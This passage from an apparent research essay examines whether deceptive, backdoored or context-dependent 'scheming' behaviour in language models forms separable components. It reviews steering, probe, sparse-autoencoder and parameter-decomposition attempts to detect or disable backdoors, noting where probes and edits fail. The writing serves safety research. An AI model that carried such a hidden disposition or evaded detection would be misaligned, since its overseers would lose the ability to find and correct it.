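To explain this, a mixture needs a component that behaves well in chat and badly in agentic tasks, and that component must have substantial weight before the safety training. A malicious persona with the same weight everywhere can't explain it, because good answers in chat would lower its weight in agentic tasks too. Suppose that before the safety training, a persona that is bad everywhere has 89% of the weight, a good one has 10%, and one that is bad only in agentic tasks has 1% (invented numbers). Chat data eliminates the first and leaves the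 other two at odds of ten to one, so the model should misbehave in only about 9% of agentic tasks. For a rate of 50%, the context-dependent persona would have to start with as much weight as the good one.

A context-dependent policy is the simpler description here. Training changed behaviour in the contexts it covered, but the change didn't carry over far enough to others. On this view, there may be no component that stays the same in both settings. Alternatively, the malicious persona may have remained intact and chat prompts just stopped selecting it, as in the last row of the table of descriptions.

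An experiment on the activations could help to show whether a model that misbehaves in agentic tasks has a persona that is also present in chat, or only a narrow rule about agentic tasks. Researchers could find the direction that separates good from bad agentic behaviour, then add it while the model is chatting. If the same persona exists in both contexts, the model should start to misbehave in chat in recognisably similar ways, and adding a random direction should have no such effect. If the model has only a narrow rule, adding the direction would have little effect on chat, even at high strength.

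The distinction affects how developers should test for partial scheming. If one persona produces both behaviours, developers might detect it in chat, where testing is easy, but if the policy depends on context, they have to test each kind of task separately.

### Trying to switch off backdoors

If a backdoor is a separate component, a defender might be able to reduce its weight without knowing the trigger. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They started from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a probe for sleeper agents, a simple detector that uses a model's activations to tell whether it is about to defect. They then steered the models along the probe's direction.

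This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a model that appears repaired may only have become worse at writing.

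Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with sparse-autoencoder features in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on triggered prompts, selected five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, and tested these features on four other backdoors. The table shows how far suppressing two of the features reduced the backdoor's success rate, and how often amplifying a third produced the backdoor's behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

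| Backdoor | Suppressing feature 33881 | Suppressing feature 25828 | Amplifying feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 89% |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by editing the weights | 42% | 5% | 10% |

Several backdoors share some of this machinery, but suppressing any single feature doesn't disable them all. Amplifying feature 3459 produced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor on 89% of clean prompts, yet suppressing it didn't weaken that backdoor. A feature can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour without being needed for it.

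The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a probe for defection, and it too was poor at switching backdoors off. It reduced the success of the sentiment and refusal backdoors by at most 4%, and its best result was a 44% reduction for a jailbreak backdoor. The features did better, but the researchers had found them using known triggers and a clean copy of the model. They would help a defender against an unknown backdoor only if it used the same features.

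Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction corresponds to one component. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the steering strength. Two other vectors each produced a different task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. Neither result would be possible if directions were simply components and steering strength were a weight.

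Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the vectors may be unusual. Nadaf's subspace came from comparing two kinds of speaker and had a matched random control, so it is more convincing than a vector trained to produce bad answers. But Hewitt sees no reason to treat vectors found by such comparisons as more natural. A safer test is to steer with a vector at several strengths, in contexts not used to find it, and check what else changes.

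Working backwards from a known bad action to its trigger has had mixed success. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that made models perform the backdoored action, then interpreted the vectors to guess which situation would normally cause it. In toy models, they recovered triggers such as a particular year, but they failed in more realistic models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks several detection methods and reports that some detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

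### Splitting up the parameters

Activations exist only while a network processes an input, so they cannot reveal a component that no available input activates. Parameters exist regardless of the input, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for analysing them directly, because developers often release a model's parameters but not its training data, and a substitute dataset may not include the anomalous inputs.

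Parameter decomposition takes this further by writing all of a network's parameters $\theta$ as a sum of simpler parts:

$$\theta=\sum_c \theta_c$$

In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method that aims to split a network into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. They first tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. If an honest and a deceptive component were separate in this sense, a developer could delete the deceptive one and leave everything else unchanged, which would be the clearest evidence that the decomposition is real.

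The method uses data to decide which parts of the network belong together. If none of the data triggers the deceptive behaviour, no input requires the deceptive part, so the requirement to use few parts per input doesn't determine how to separate it from other unused parameters. The decomposition might still show that the network contains parameters that ordinary inputs never require. That would be a reason for suspicion, but large networks could have many harmless parameters like that.

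Attempts to delete a bad disposition from a model's parameters have not worked so far. Nadaf tried three edits on fine-tuned models, and none removed the misalignment. After one edit, adding the persona subspace to the activations brought back the misaligned tendency as strongly as before. About 97% of the original pattern had also re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear. All three edits translated the subspace into parameters in a similar way, so a better translation might work.

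### Components that share knowledge and skills

Deceptive and honest components both need to understand language, recognise their situation and carry out plans. Storing these abilities twice would waste a network's limited capacity. If the components share them, one component's effect on behaviour cannot be changed entirely independently of the other's.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports this picture. It compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with backdoors or emergent misalignment, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had learned in pretraining. The comparison also helped auditors find hidden behaviours, so a bad component can be detectable even if it shares machinery with the rest of the network.

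A smaller case shows how one mechanism can produce both good and bad answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but when the user added a statement of harmful intent, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature and kept parts of the network from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%. Inside the network, this looks more like interference with a single question-answering mechanism than the harmful statement shifting weight between a knowledgeable component and an ignorant one, though the outputs alone could be described either way.

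The argument for sharing is limited because two behaviours can use the same knowledge and still have separate switches. The program-length argument depends on such sharing, since adding a 40-bit clause to an honest hypothesis makes a deceptive one that has all the same abilities and is only 40 bits longer. A developer could in principle remove the clause and keep the abilities. In the backdoor experiments, a few features had large effects on particular backdoors, which gives some hope that this is possible, but Nadaf's results suggest that a switch can be hard to separate from the ability it controls.

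Shared skills also mean that a deceptive component can become more dangerous while its weight stays the same. Suppose the component has 1% of the weight and its plan takes 20 steps, each of which succeeds with a probability of 0.8 at the network's general level of skill. The plan then succeeds 1.2% of the time when the network attempts it. If ordinary, honest training on data that both components predict equally well raises the probability to 0.95 per step, the plan succeeds 36% of the time, or about 31 times as often. In a Bayesian mixture, the same data would change neither the ratio of the components' weights nor what either component can do.
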